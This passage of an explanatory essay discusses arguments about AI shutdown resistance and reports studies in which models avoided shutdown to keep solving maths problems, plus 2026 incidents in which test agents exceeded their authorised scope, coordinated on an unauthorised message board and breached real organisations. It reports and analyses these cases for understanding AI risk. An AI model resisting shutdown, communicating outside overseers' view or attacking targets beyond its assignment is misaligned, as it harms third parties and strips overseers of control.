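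Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to achieve as the theorems suggest. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but would rather drop it when asked. Thornley's 2024 theorem assumes that an agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the switch, not about the interference itself. An agent that cares about people's wishes may well object to interfering once somebody has asked it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be harmful, which an agent that cares about harm would take into account.

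This fairly describes an agent with roughly decent values. Thornley intends his proposal for the case where training has failed to produce such an agent, so the two disagree mainly about how likely that failure is.

Thorstad finds the experimental evidence for resistance to shutdown weak. In the most thorough study he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions also told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 avoided it in 2% of runs.

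Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when the instructions explained exactly how to allow the shutdown or gave a reason for it. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish an assignment under unclear instructions, and is mild evidence against a strong drive to stay on. Their earlier resistance also shows that a model can resist shutdown without an ambitious goal, since they were only solving some maths problems.

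### How limits held in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

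METR thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, not steal the answers. If so, a task as limited as an exam had serious effects on an unrelated company because outside information seemed useful for it. This is the same pattern as the broom that diverts a river to be sure of filling one cauldron. The incident isn't evidence that the agents wanted anything after the exam. The exam also called for hacking, so an agent with a more ordinary job might have been less likely to try it.

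Limits can also fail because people set them up wrongly. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. The breaches were attributed to misconfigured tests. The same behaviour might have been harmless if the tests had been confined in the way Anthropic thought they were.

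The UK AI Security Institute has tested how often models go beyond their assignment when the targets are simulated. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so the figures measure behaviour without one of the usual safeguards. They count departures from the assignment, whatever the reason.

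Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). A model could fail this way because it pursues its assigned tasks too persistently, or because it has aims that go beyond them. Tighter permissions and clearer instructions might be enough if the model is only too persistent, but a model with further aims would still have a reason to look for gaps in its limits after it had finished the task.
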